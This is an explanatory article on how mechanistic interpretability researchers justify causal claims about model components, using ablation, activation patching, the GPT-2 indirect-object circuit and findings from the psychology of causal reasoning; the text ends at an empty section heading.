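# How interpretability researchers decide that a model component caused a behavior

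## What interpretability researchers test and how

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal parts. Developers choose how to train a network, but they do not write the procedures it ends up using, and the result is a very large set of undocumented numbers. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast interpretability with behavioral evaluation, which looks only at outputs.

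Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, and its meaning has since broadened. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four uses. The narrowest requires research to make a causal claim by finding the mechanisms inside the network that lead from input to output. For example, the claim "this part puts the name into the answer" implies that the answer would have been different if the part had done something else.

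*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering a network into three steps. Researchers break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. They judge whether a component caused a behavior in the last step, but the first two steps determine which components are candidates.

### The parts of a transformer

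Most current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, as a candidate for the next token. The softmax function converts logits to probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. The difference between two logits therefore determines the ratio between the two probabilities. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely, and a token whose logit is 3 higher is about 20 times as likely.

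GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers between the tokens and the scores. At each token position, the model keeps a list of numbers that starts as a code for the token and its place in the text. Each layer computes something from this list and adds the result back to it. The running sum is called the residual stream.

A layer adds to the stream in two stages. In the first, attention heads move information from earlier words to later ones. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in all. A head assigns a weight to each position it can read from, and researchers say it "attends" to the positions with large weights. To set the weights, the head computes a query at the receiving position and compares it with a key computed at each position it can read from. The head then collects a value from each position in proportion to the weights and writes the result to the stream.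 An explanation has to account separately for where a head reads and what it writes. In the second stage, a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position by itself.

After the last layer, the model rescales the residual stream and converts it into logits, the scores for each possible next token. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can calculate how much of a token's logit came directly from one head, such as head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero). The result is approximate because the rescaling depends on everything else in the sum. It also leaves out the head's indirect effect through later layers that use its output.

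A component is any part that an experimenter can isolate and change, such as a head, a neuron, a whole layer, or a direction in the space of possible activity. Heads are convenient because the architecture already defines them, but that does not make them the right units. Sharkey and colleagues point to evidence that single heads, like single neurons, respond to several unrelated things, and conclude that networks do not naturally divide into their architectural components.

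### Ablation, patching and the logit difference

Suppose a language model has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Only "Mary" makes good sense as the next word. The logit difference is the model's score for the right answer, "Mary", minus its score for a chosen wrong answer, such as "John".

In a toy model, three heads, A, B and C, write at the last position. Before they act, the names Mary and John each have a score of 10. Head A adds 4 to Mary and 1 to John. Head B adds 2 to Mary and 0.5 to John. Head C subtracts 1 from Mary and 0.5 from John. Mary ends on 15 and John on 11, a logit difference of 4. An experimenter can measure head A's contribution in several ways.

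| Change to head A | Mary | John | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| Set its output to zero | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Set its output to its average over other sentences (+1.5 for Mary, +1 for John) | 12.5 | 11 | 1.5 |
| Copy its output from a sentence where John is the right answer (+1 for Mary, +4 for John) | 12 | 14 | −2 |

The second and third rows are ablations, which remove a component's contribution. The last row is activation patching, in which the experimenter copies a component's activity from one run of the model into another to see whether the behavior transfers too. Here it does, because the toy model now ranks John higher.

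The same head has an effect of 3, 2.5 or 6, depending on what replaces its output. All three numbers are correct, but an effect size means little unless the reader knows which replacement was used. Setting the output to zero shows what happens when the head writes nothing, a state that may never have occurred in training. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found this kind of ablation noisy, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on the average activity of earlier ones. Replacing the output with its average removes only the information that varies between sentences. Patching replaces that information with information for the opposite answer.

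The result also depends on the measure. The logit difference between Mary and John cancels anything that raises both logits equally, which helps isolate the choice between the two names. But it would also miss a head that added 5 to the logit of every name in the vocabulary, even if the model could not have produced any name without that head.

In a real transformer, unlike in the toy example, changing A also changes B's input if B sits in a later layer. The measured effect then mixes A's direct effect on the output with its effect through B. Wang and colleagues separate the two with a variant they call path patching. They run the model on the original sentence and on a second one, then hold every head at its original activity except the one under study, which takes its activity from the second run. They record the change at a chosen destination, such as the logits or the query of a later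 head. In a final run, they insert only that change and measure the logit difference.

### The circuit for indirect object identification

The sentence about Mary and John comes from the best-known case in the field. In this task, called indirect object identification, a sentence mentions two people and then names one of them again as the giver, and the model should complete it with the other name. According to Bau Lab's *Circuit Discovery*, a university course page, researchers mostly probed or patched single places in a network until 2022. Wang and colleagues, most of them at Redwood Research, instead tried to trace a circuit, meaning a set of components and connections said to carry out one behavior from end to end.

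They generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in names from a list of 100 English first names. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small's logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the wrong one. A gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely. The model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model, which may reflect a stricter scoring rule, such as requiring the right name to score above every other token.

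Wang and colleagues propose an algorithm with three steps: find all the names so far, discard any that occurs twice, and output the remaining name. They attribute these steps to 26 attention heads in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Reported job |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | Attend from the last word to "Mary" and copy that name to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend in the same way but lower the name's score |
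| S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) | 4 | Keep the name movers from attending to "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Signal, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before |
| Induction heads | 4 | Give the same signal by another route |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Pass information about the first "John" to the word after it, where the induction heads pick it up |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over the copying when an experimenter ablates the name movers |

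The count of 26 includes three heads with blurred attention patterns, which *Interpretability in the Wild* calls "fuzzy". The paper's abstract on the conference website gives 28, and later papers use other totals.

The team started at the output and worked backward. They replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits with the contribution it made on a sentence of the same form containing three unrelated names. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Replacing the contribution of head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, while replacing that of 10.7 or 11.10 raised it.

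The first three heads attended strongly to the right name, with an average attention weight of 0.59. The more a head attended to a name, the more its output favored that name (a correlation above 0.81). To check whether the heads copy names in general, the team computed what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Based on this evidence, the team called the three heads "name movers".

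What makes the name movers attend to Mary and not to John? Path patching into their queries singled out four heads in layers 7 and 8. With those four patched, the name movers attended more to the first "John". The four S-inhibition heads appear to send two signals, one carrying the identity of the repeated name and the other its position. Wang and colleagues built sentences in which one signal or the other pointed the wrong way and patched in the four heads' output from them. Reversing the identity signal cut the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77. Reversing the position signal took it to −0.99, and reversing both took it to −3.16, so that the model favored John almost as strongly as it had favored Mary. A simple sum fits these results well:

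logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × identity

Position is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one. Identity uses the same values, plus 0 for an unrelated name.

The team then traced back one more step, to the heads that supply this information. Some attend from the second "John" to the first, and the team called these "duplicate-token heads". Others attend to the word just after the first "John", as induction heads do. Earlier work had described induction heads as continuing repeated sequences. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, the head raises the score of B when A appears again. The team confirmed this behavior on random repeated tokens. In the name task, however, the same heads seem to pass on a position instead, and the team did not work out how. The team also reports skipping some checks on both groups for lack of time, so the role labels in the table rest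 on unequal amounts of evidence.

Wang and colleagues then tested the whole circuit for faithfulness, meaning how closely the circuit on its own reproduces what the full model does. When they ablated every head outside the circuit by replacing its output with its average, the logit difference was 0.46 lower than the full model's, which left 87% of it. A reduced circuit of 13 heads was more faithful, missing by only 0.1, so the faithfulness result alone is not strong support for the larger circuit.

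"Interpretability in the Wild" added two criteria. Completeness requires the circuit and the full model to behave similarly when the experimenter removes the same heads from both. The 26-head circuit did better than the 13-head one when the team removed random sets or whole groups of heads. But when the team searched for the sets that caused the largest mismatches, it found mismatches of up to 3.09, nearly the whole effect, and the two circuits did about equally badly. Minimality requires every head to make a difference in some setting. Each head did, though for some the difference was as small as 1% of the original score.

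The researchers also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. Adding "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses made the model prefer the wrong name 23% of the time. In control sentences, where the added clause repeated John instead, the figure was 0.4%. The researchers concede that a person could have thought of this trick without knowing anything about the circuit.

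The account covers only attention. Ablating any single MLP after the first did little harm, but ablating all of them together left the model unable to do the task. The team did not investigate what the MLPs contribute.

The paper nonetheless became a standard. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, interpretability researcher Neel Nanda described it as perhaps the third well-understood circuit in a real model. Today's language models have learned about it from their training data. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 describes the main groups of heads and their functions, though it credits the work to Anthropic.

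### Cues to causation

In psychology, a cue is information that makes people more willing to call one thing the cause of another. Lagnado, Waldmann and colleagues (2007), in *Beyond covariation*, argue that people think about causes mainly in terms of structure, or what leads to what, and that they infer this structure from several cues: statistical data, temporal order, intervention and coherence with prior knowledge.

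Covariation, the tendency of a candidate cause and an effect to occur together and be absent together, cannot by itself show that one causes the other. A falling barometer goes with bad weather, but moving the needle does not bring rain. Waldmann, Hagmayer and Blaisdell, in *Beyond the Information Given*, describe an experiment on whether people understand this difference between observing and intervening. Participants received identical data on three invented hormones. Some had learned that the hormone pixin causes both sonin and xanthan, others that sonin causes pixin, which causes xanthan. All then predicted what would happen in animals when experimenters either observed sonin in their blood or injected it. If pixin causes both other hormones, injecting sonin should leave xanthan unchanged, but if the three form a chain, it should raise xanthan. Participants' predictions closely followed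 this pattern, although none of them had seen an injection.

Temporal order works more like a gate in the model of Einhorn and Hogarth (1983), in *A Theory of Diagnostic Inference*. Their list of cues differs somewhat: temporal order, contiguity (closeness in time or space), covariation, and similarity between cause and effect. The strength of an explanation taken alone is

strength = g × (a × contiguity + b × covariation + c × similarity)

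where a, b and c are weights. The factor g is 0 if the supposed cause came after the effect, or if the two are too unlike, and 1 otherwise. High covariation can make up for low contiguity, but nothing makes up for the wrong order. When Einhorn and Hogarth varied three of the cues across eight short scenarios, covariation and similarity moved people's judgments as predicted. Contiguity did so only in a second experiment that made it more conspicuous.

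In their model, people also reduce the strength of an explanation for each alternative they think of, and they subtract more when the explanation was strong to begin with. In the simplest version, they subtract the product of the two strengths, so a rival at 0.5 lowers an explanation from 0.8 to 0.4, or from 0.3 to 0.15. An explanation keeps its full strength if no rival comes to mind, even if one exists.

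Prior knowledge can outweigh the other cues. In *Causal Mechanisms*, Johnson and Ahn (2017) describe a medical study in which duct tape removed warts in 85% of cases and freezing in 60%. They suggest that many people will doubt this result until they hear how it might work. The proposed explanation is that the tape irritates the skin, which prompts the immune system to attack the virus. In one experiment they review, people were more willing to blame an accident on a driver when told that the driver could not drive than when told that the driver was much more likely than others to have accidents, even though a separate group had rated the two statements as implying the same covariation. Most of this research tested laypeople, but one study in the review also tested scientists, and both groups gave less weight to data that contradicted a theory they already held.

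Each of the four cues that Lagnado and colleagues name has a counterpart in the case for the name-mover circuit.

| Cue | Evidence in an interpretability paper | Example from the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Covariation | A component is active when the behavior occurs | The more a name mover attends to a name, the more it favors that name |
| Temporal order | A component sits in an earlier layer, or acts at an earlier word, than what it is said to influence | S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8, name movers in layers 9 and 10 |
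| Intervention | Ablation, patching or steering (pushing the model along an internal direction) changes the output | Replacing the output of head 9.9 lowers the logit difference |
| Fit with prior knowledge | The components form a procedure that a person can follow | Find the names, drop the repeated one, output the other |

This pairing is an analogy that needs testing. The participants in these experiments judged cases about hammers and watch glass, hormones, and car accidents rather than attention patterns, so the results don't measure how interpretability researchers judge causes.

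The analogy is also weaker in some rows than in others. A layer cannot influence an earlier one within a single pass, so researchers know the direction of influence from the architecture rather than guessing it from timing. They can also repeat an intervention thousands of times on identical copies of the system, which no doctor or accident investigator can do. The match is closest for prior knowledge. Any reader would have devised the three-step procedure for the name task, so it is easy to believe before anyone has run an ablation. The psychology research suggests that such a plausible procedure would make the later evidence look stronger than it is, though it has not shown the effect in interpretability researchers.

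## What it means to say a component caused a behavior

"Head 9.9 caused the model to answer Mary" can mean several things. The weakest reading is that the head made some difference to the scores. Stronger readings are that the model would have failed without the head, or that the head's output is enough to produce the answer. It may also mean that the head did a particular job, such as copying a name, or that the model has no other way of reaching the answer. An experiment can support one of these claims without bearing on the others.

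Saying that a component caused a behavior involves a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces this idea from David Hume to the philosopher David Lewis. In Lewis's 1973 definition, an event E causally depends on C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. Most causal methods in interpretability apply this test by changing a component and checking whether the output changes.

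### Baselines, prompts and Pearl's levels

"Had C not occurred" is incomplete until someone says what happens instead. As the toy model showed, the size of an effect depends on what replaces the component's output. The replacement also determines what the experiment tests. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of a model that continues "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in activity from "The Louvre is in" locates components that deal with the landmark, while patching from the same sentence in Italian locates components that register the language. Comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" will miss any component that registers only that the answer should be a country, because that component does the same thing in both sentences.

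Replacing a head's output with its average also requires choosing which inputs to average over. When Wang and colleagues ablated heads in the name task, they used averages over sentences with three unrelated names. Every sentence in the task repeats a name, so an average over those sentences would have preserved the information that some name occurs twice, which the circuit relies on.

A causal claim also covers either one prompt or a class of prompts. An average drop of 1 in the logit difference could come from a drop of 1 on every prompt or from a drop of 10 on a tenth of them. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal questions help to keep such claims apart. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply them to a model that refuses harmful requests:

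- **Association:** Does a component's activity predict refusal? If so, an observer can read off from the component whether the model will refuse.
- **Intervention:** Does changing the activity change how often the model refuses? If so, the component affects refusal on the kind of prompts tested.
- **Counterfactual:** On one prompt where the model gave a harmful answer, would a certain change have made it refuse? A positive answer covers that run only.

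Evidence from one level does not by itself establish a claim at the next. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. But Mueller, one of those colleagues, wrote two years earlier that counterfactuals are easy to obtain in neural networks because researchers control the whole computation.

The two statements are compatible if they concern different counterfactuals. An experimenter can run the same prompt through the same network twice, change one activation the second time, and measure exactly how the output changes for that prompt. But to find out whether the model would have refused if it had recognized the request as harmful, the experimenter must first know which activity amounts to recognizing harm and decide what to hold fixed while changing it.

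### Five claims and the evidence for each

The levels in this table mostly follow Joshi and colleagues.

| Claim about a component | Evidence it needs | Level |
|---|---|---|
| It contributes | Changing it changes the output more than a comparable change elsewhere does | Intervention |
| It is necessary | The behavior fails without it | Intervention for a rate of failure, counterfactual for a particular prompt |
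| It is sufficient | Inserting its activity produces the behavior | Intervention |
| It plays a named role | Changing only what the role label names changes the output to match | Counterfactual, with a justified link between activity and label |
| It is the only mechanism | The other candidates fail | Counterfactual, with a stated range of alternatives |

Heimersheim and Nanda associate necessity with noising and sufficiency with denoising, the two directions of patching. In noising, the experimenter copies activity from a corrupted prompt into a normal run to find what breaks the behavior. In denoising, they copy activity from the normal prompt into a corrupted run to find what restores it.

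An imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" illustrates the difference between noising and denoising. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then turns the combination into a higher score for "Prize". Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the behavior, so both are necessary. Denoising the head alone does nothing, because the corrupted prompt still lacks the word "Peace". Denoising the neuron restores the answer, but only because the activity copied from the original prompt already includes the head's effect.

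Barez and colleagues define a component as sufficient if the behavior occurs when only that component is active, and they propose denoising as the test. But the rest of the network still runs during denoising, so a positive result shows only that the component is enough given what the other parts do on the corrupted prompt. The faithfulness test for the name circuit comes closer to the definition because it ablated every head outside the circuit.

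Necessity has a different weakness. If two components can each do the job, ablating either one changes nothing, and the test misses both.

If A causes B and B causes C, A does not always cause C. Mueller borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the boulder did not save the hiker, who would have lived if it had never moved. Similarly, an early head can affect a later head, and the later head can affect the answer, even though the early head makes no difference to the answer. Mueller recommends reading each link in a circuit as a local claim unless all the information has to pass through the middle component.

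A role label is a claim about the information a component handles. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes information that a neuron encodes from information that the model uses. A neuron labeled "years between 2000 and 2003" encodes those years if it activates on them and on nothing else. To test whether the model uses that information, the paper proposes running prompts such as "The year after 2001 is" and replacing the neuron's activity with its value on another year. If the model does use it, the answer should change to match. The researchers tested some of the highest-scoring labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL and found no evidence that the neurons passed the labeled concepts on to the output.

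An intervention that changes a behavior may show only that the behavior depends on that part of the network, not what the part contributes. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) examines whether a model's explanation of its answer to a multiple-choice question draws on a hint in the question that names a wrong option. Disrupting any part of the network that the model needs for fluent writing will change the explanation, so a change alone doesn't show that the explanation draws on the hint. The paper proposes a stricter test, in which replacing one hint's representation with another's must move the explanation toward the new hint, and must do so more than a matched intervention that carries no information about the hint.

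A similar distinction applies to a whole circuit, between matching the model's outputs and matching how the model produces them. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call the first behavioral faithfulness and the second explanatory faithfulness, which requires the steps of the explanation to match the activity in the model's layers. Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% measures behavioral faithfulness.

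Calling a mechanism "the circuit" rather than "a circuit" implies that it is the only one that produces the behavior. This is the hardest claim to support, because even correct causal methods can yield many explanations of the same behavior, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns.

### A worked example: name features in GPT-2

An independent researcher's study of the name task shows how far one set of results can support these claims. The study uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a model's activity as a sum of many directions, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) had used this method to find interpretable features in a one-layer transformer.

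In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) proposes five stages of analysis: state in advance what to look for, extract candidate features, test them by intervention, test them on different prompts, and measure how well they would work in use. Munigety trained an autoencoder with 1,024 features on GPT-2 small's layer 9 activity at the last word of 2,000 prompts built from 16 names. For every name, at least one feature was strongly active (an average of 30 to 52) when that name was the right answer and only weakly active (0 to 7) when it was the repeated name.

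This is association. Munigety then ablated each of the ten most selective features, one at a time, by subtracting its contribution. On prompts where the feature's own name was the right answer, the logit difference fell by 0.67 on average. On other prompts it hardly moved. Ablating several features together gave these results over all prompts:

| Features ablated | Average logit difference | Right name ahead |
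|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.71 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.60 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 3.47 | 98.4% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 98.4% |
| 15 | 3.33 | 98.4% |

The features therefore contribute to the behavior but aren't necessary for it. After a drop of 0.67 from about 3.8, the right name is still roughly 22 times as likely as the wrong one, compared with 43 times before. If the features had been necessary, removing those for five of the 16 names would have lowered accuracy to about 69%.

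Munigety also concludes that the features are collectively unnecessary and that the network has redundant pathways, but the table is weaker evidence for this. The ten most selective features are each selective for a different name, so ablating all ten removes at most one feature specific to the right answer on any given prompt. The average drop is about what this dilution predicts. If five of the 16 names each lose 0.67, the average drop should be 0.21, and it was 0.24. For ten names, it should be 0.42, and it was 0.39. A better test of the collective claim would ablate every feature that responds to "Mary" on prompts where Mary is the answer. The lead that remains after ablation also doesn't have to come from backup pathways, since other components may add their own contributions to the score.

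The lack of effect on other prompts partly follows from how Munigety chose the features, so it is weaker evidence for the role labels than it appears. Subtracting a feature changes very little on prompts where it is barely active. A stricter control would use Mary's prompts and subtract an equally large contribution that is unrelated to Mary.

Munigety's fourth stage shows how much the claim depends on the class of prompts. In reworded sentences of the form "After Mary and John arrived at the beach, it was John who handed a pen to", the features remained active, but the average effect of ablating one fell to 0.42. Patching head 9.9 had almost the same effect as before (0.96, compared with 1.02). In this comparison, Munigety gives the features' effect on the original wording as 0.89, not 0.67, and the figure for the "Sid" feature varies between 0.34 and 0.85 in different parts of the paper,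 so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

The most selective of the ten features were not the most influential either, and selectivity had a correlation of −0.56 with the effect of ablation. Ten features are too few to establish a general rule, but the result is a reason not to assume that the most selective features matter most. None of these ablations tests whether a feature is sufficient to produce the behavior. To test that, Munigety would have to insert the "Mary" feature where another name is the right answer and see whether the model switches to Mary.

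### Identification assumptions

Concluding from "ablating this feature lowered the score" that "the model uses this feature to represent Mary" requires assumptions that the ablation does not test. In causal inference, evidence identifies a quantity if, together with stated assumptions, it leaves only one possible value. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) list the assumptions behind common interpretability methods. For activation patching, they name three: the components under study account for all the causal pathways, patching does not switch on normally dormant pathways, and the chosen measure reflects the behavior of interest. For sparse autoencoders, they include the assumptions that the features match the model's own units and do not break down into simpler ones.

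Claims that a component caused a behavior rest on assumptions that can fail. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that patching a single direction can change the model's answer through a normally dormant pathway. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) reports that larger autoencoders find features that smaller ones miss, and that many features break down into combinations of others.

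Lin and Liu audited how often papers disclose such assumptions. They chose ten papers to cover four kinds of method, and one person coded them. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions in part. Two made an explicit causal claim in the abstract, and the other eight made an implicit one. Five treated a validation score, such as faithfulness, as causal support without saying what would have to be true for the score to identify a cause, and three more did so in part.

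Two people independently reviewed the titles, abstracts and basic publication data of a second sample of 30 papers. They recorded no sections on identification assumptions, but this adds little to the first result because an abstract would rarely reveal whether the main text has such a section. The count of papers that substituted a validation score was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements.

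The coders agreed only modestly. On whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, they agreed in 57% of cases, with a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.43 for the substitution of validation scores. Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement on disclosure supports their case, since clear statements would be easy to code, but it could equally mean that the coding rules were unclear.

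Several descriptions of the audited papers also do not match the originals:

- Lin and Liu write that Wang and colleagues patched 10 attention heads. The circuit has 26, and the search for it covered every head in the model.
- They fault the same team for never engaging with the problem of parallel pathways that Makelov and colleagues raised. That paper came out later, and it uses the name circuit as a reference point instead of refuting it. Wang and colleagues had also addressed the problem themselves, through the backup heads and the completeness test. The audit nevertheless records no falsifiability test for them.
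- They place Bricken and colleagues' features in GPT-2 instead of a one-layer transformer. They also attribute to that team the assumption that its features were atomic, while the team called itself "agnostic" on whether models are really composed of features.
- They write that Huang and colleagues ablated single neurons and assumed that these were the right units. Huang and colleagues swapped activity between inputs, and openly questioned whether neurons are the right level of analysis.

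These errors make the individual codes less trustworthy. They are less likely to affect the finding that none of the ten papers has a section dedicated to its assumptions. But that finding is about a format that Lin and Liu borrow from econometrics, and a paper can discuss its assumptions without giving them a section.

Joshi and colleagues coded 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They inferred the strength of a claim from its verbs, such as "encodes" or "mediates". Researchers may use these verbs out of convention, so the result is better evidence of how much readers could over-read the papers than of what the researchers believed.

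### Does a useful claim need all its assumptions?

Lin and Liu want every paper that makes a causal claim to number its assumptions, test or stress at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if those assumptions failed. One reply is that interpretability is closer to engineering than to causal science, so findings should be judged by their usefulness. Neel Nanda and others have defended a version of this view, in which researchers choose measurable tasks that stand in for an ultimate goal and judge methods by their results. Leask similarly allows that autoencoders may be useful even if they do not find a model's true units. Lin and Liu also acknowledge the worry that compulsory sections on assumptions would fill up with boilerplate.

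Lin and Liu reply that their rule covers only papers that use causal language, and that anyone can avoid it by describing results as associations. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it carries over to other conditions, and they cite model edits that stop working when someone paraphrases the prompt. Their argument is persuasive when people rely on a result outside the test conditions, but it doesn't show that a paper must list all its assumptions, which no paper could do. A more workable rule would require papers to state the assumptions that, if false, would change what a reader does with the finding.

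Researchers need different evidence about a component for different uses. Munigety also tested the name features as monitors that flag when a model is about to give a particular name. The features separated the two kinds of test prompt perfectly, even on reworded prompts, where ablating them had half the effect. A monitor needs only a reliable association, so its user can ignore whether the feature is necessary or whether the autoencoder found the model's true units. The user does need to know that the negative examples did not contain the name, because a feature that only detected the word "Mary" would have passed the same test. Someone who wanted to stop the model from answering "Mary" by ablating the feature would need the causal claim to hold, including for sentences that Munigety did not write.

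## Components that are active when the behavior occurs

Most hypotheses about a component begin when someone notices that it is active during the behavior. To find such components, researchers list a neuron's top-activating examples, the inputs on which it is most active, and look for what these have in common. They plot which words an attention head attends to. They train a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict a property of the input, such as whether a movie review is positive. They also search for selective neurons, which respond strongly to one class of inputs and weakly to the others. These methods take little compute and can screen thousands of components, but they only record what the model does, without changing a component to see what happens.

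### Measuring covariation

Suppose a researcher runs a model on 100 prompts and notes each time whether a certain neuron is active and whether the model refuses to answer.

| | Model refuses | Model answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron active | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Neuron inactive | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The usual measure of covariation, ΔP ("delta P"), is how much more often the effect occurs with the candidate cause than without it:

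ΔP = P(effect given cause) − P(effect given no cause)

Here the difference is 40/70 − 10/30, or 0.24. Cheng and Novick (1992), in *Covariation in Natural Causal Induction*, proposed that people find causes by estimating this difference.

ΔP makes a cause look weak when the effect is common anyway, because a cause cannot add a refusal where the model would have refused regardless. Cheng later proposed a measure that corrects for this, called causal power:

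causal power = ΔP / (1 − P(effect given no cause))

In the example, the ratio is 0.24 / 0.67, or 0.36. The model refused a third of the prompts on which the neuron was inactive, so it would probably have refused about 23 of the 70 prompts on which the neuron was active anyway. Only the remaining 47 could show an effect of the neuron, and the model refused 17 of those.

This reasoning assumes that other causes of refusal are equally common whether or not the neuron is active. That is often false inside a network, because components respond to the same input. Suppose 75 of the 100 prompts mention a weapon. The model refuses two-thirds of these and none of the others, and the neuron also tends to respond to mentions of weapons.

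| | Refusals with neuron active | Refusals with neuron inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon mentioned | 40 of 60 | 10 of 15 |
| No weapon mentioned | 0 of 10 | 0 of 15 |

The totals are the same as before, but within each row ΔP is now 0. The neuron and the refusals both depend on the weapon, and there is no evidence in the data that one affects the other. Cheng and Novick describe the same check for a barometer and a storm. Among occasions when the air pressure fell, the barometer reading no longer predicts the storm. The check works only for common causes that the researcher has thought of and recorded.

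ΔP also depends on which cases are compared, which Cheng and Novick call the focal set. Lightning covaries with forest fires, but oxygen is present in every forest, so its ΔP can't be calculated there, and people call it an enabling condition instead of a cause. The same applies to a component that behaves identically in every sentence of the name task.

### What top-activating examples leave out

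A list of top-activating examples includes only the most active cases from the first row of the refusal table. It doesn't show how often the model refuses when the neuron is inactive. If the model had refused 17 of the 30 prompts where the neuron is inactive, instead of 10, ΔP would be 0 and the list would be the same.

Psychologists have found that people often neglect cases where the cause or the effect is absent. In an experiment Jan Smedslund published in 1963, nurses looked through cards recording whether patients had a certain symptom and a certain disease. The two were unrelated, yet most of the nurses saw a connection, and many justified it by pointing to the patients who had both. Later experiments by Edward Wasserman and others found that people typically give the most weight to cases where cause and effect are both present, and the least to cases where both are absent. But in the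 research that Cheng and Novick review, participants used different shortcuts in different tasks. Cheng and Novick argue that many apparent biases disappear once it is clear which cases people had in mind. None of these experiments tested interpretability researchers.

Giving extra weight to joint occurrences can also be reasonable. If a feature is active on 1% of inputs, a behavior occurs on 1%, and the two are unrelated, they will coincide on about one input in 10,000. Both will be absent on about 98%. A few coincidences in a small random sample are therefore strong evidence of an association, while thousands of joint absences add little. This extra weight is useful for sparse autoencoder features, which are designed to be active rarely, but not for a neuron that is active on 70% of prompts.

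Researchers sometimes compute an input that activates a neuron as strongly as possible, instead of searching a dataset for one. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, repeat an example from Ferenc Huszár of how this can mislead. If a neuron responds to images of random noise, the computed image could be a plain gray square, which looks nothing like the noise that the neuron responds to in practice.

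### Neurons in BERT that changed their meaning

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for meaningful neurons in the language model BERT. They ran it on 624,712 sentences from four collections and recorded the last layer's activity at a special token that stands for the whole sentence. Neuron 221 seemed easy to interpret within a single collection, but its apparent meaning changed between collections. The Quora questions that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences described historical events and began with a date, and the top sentences from novels described a character taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase.

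To find out how common this was, two annotators examined each of 87 sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the sentences that most strongly activated either a single neuron or a random direction, which is an arbitrary weighted mix of all 768 neurons. The annotators didn't know which sets came from random directions.

| Ten sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
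|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. The comparison with random directions raises a more serious problem, because if an arbitrary mix of neurons yields a pattern as often as a single neuron does, finding a pattern is no evidence that the neuron is a natural unit of the model.

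Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. First, the collections occupy largely separate regions of BERT's activity space, so the sentences at the far end of any direction differ in kind between collections. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end tend to resemble each other whatever the direction represents. Third, the results depended on the annotators. Some found about three times as many patterns per direction as others, and in 15 of the 29 random sets, at least one of the set's two annotators saw a pattern. The annotators appear to have been members of the research team, so this is a rare measurement of how people who do such work judge patterns, although it covers only six of them.

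Some patterns did hold across all four collections. The team also sorted the sentences in each collection into five groups by a neuron's activity and counted how often common words appeared in each group. In any single collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with the neuron's activity for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. It did so in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs. That fraction is small but far larger than chance would produce, since a random ordering has a 1.7% probability of being steady in a single collection.

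### Selective neurons

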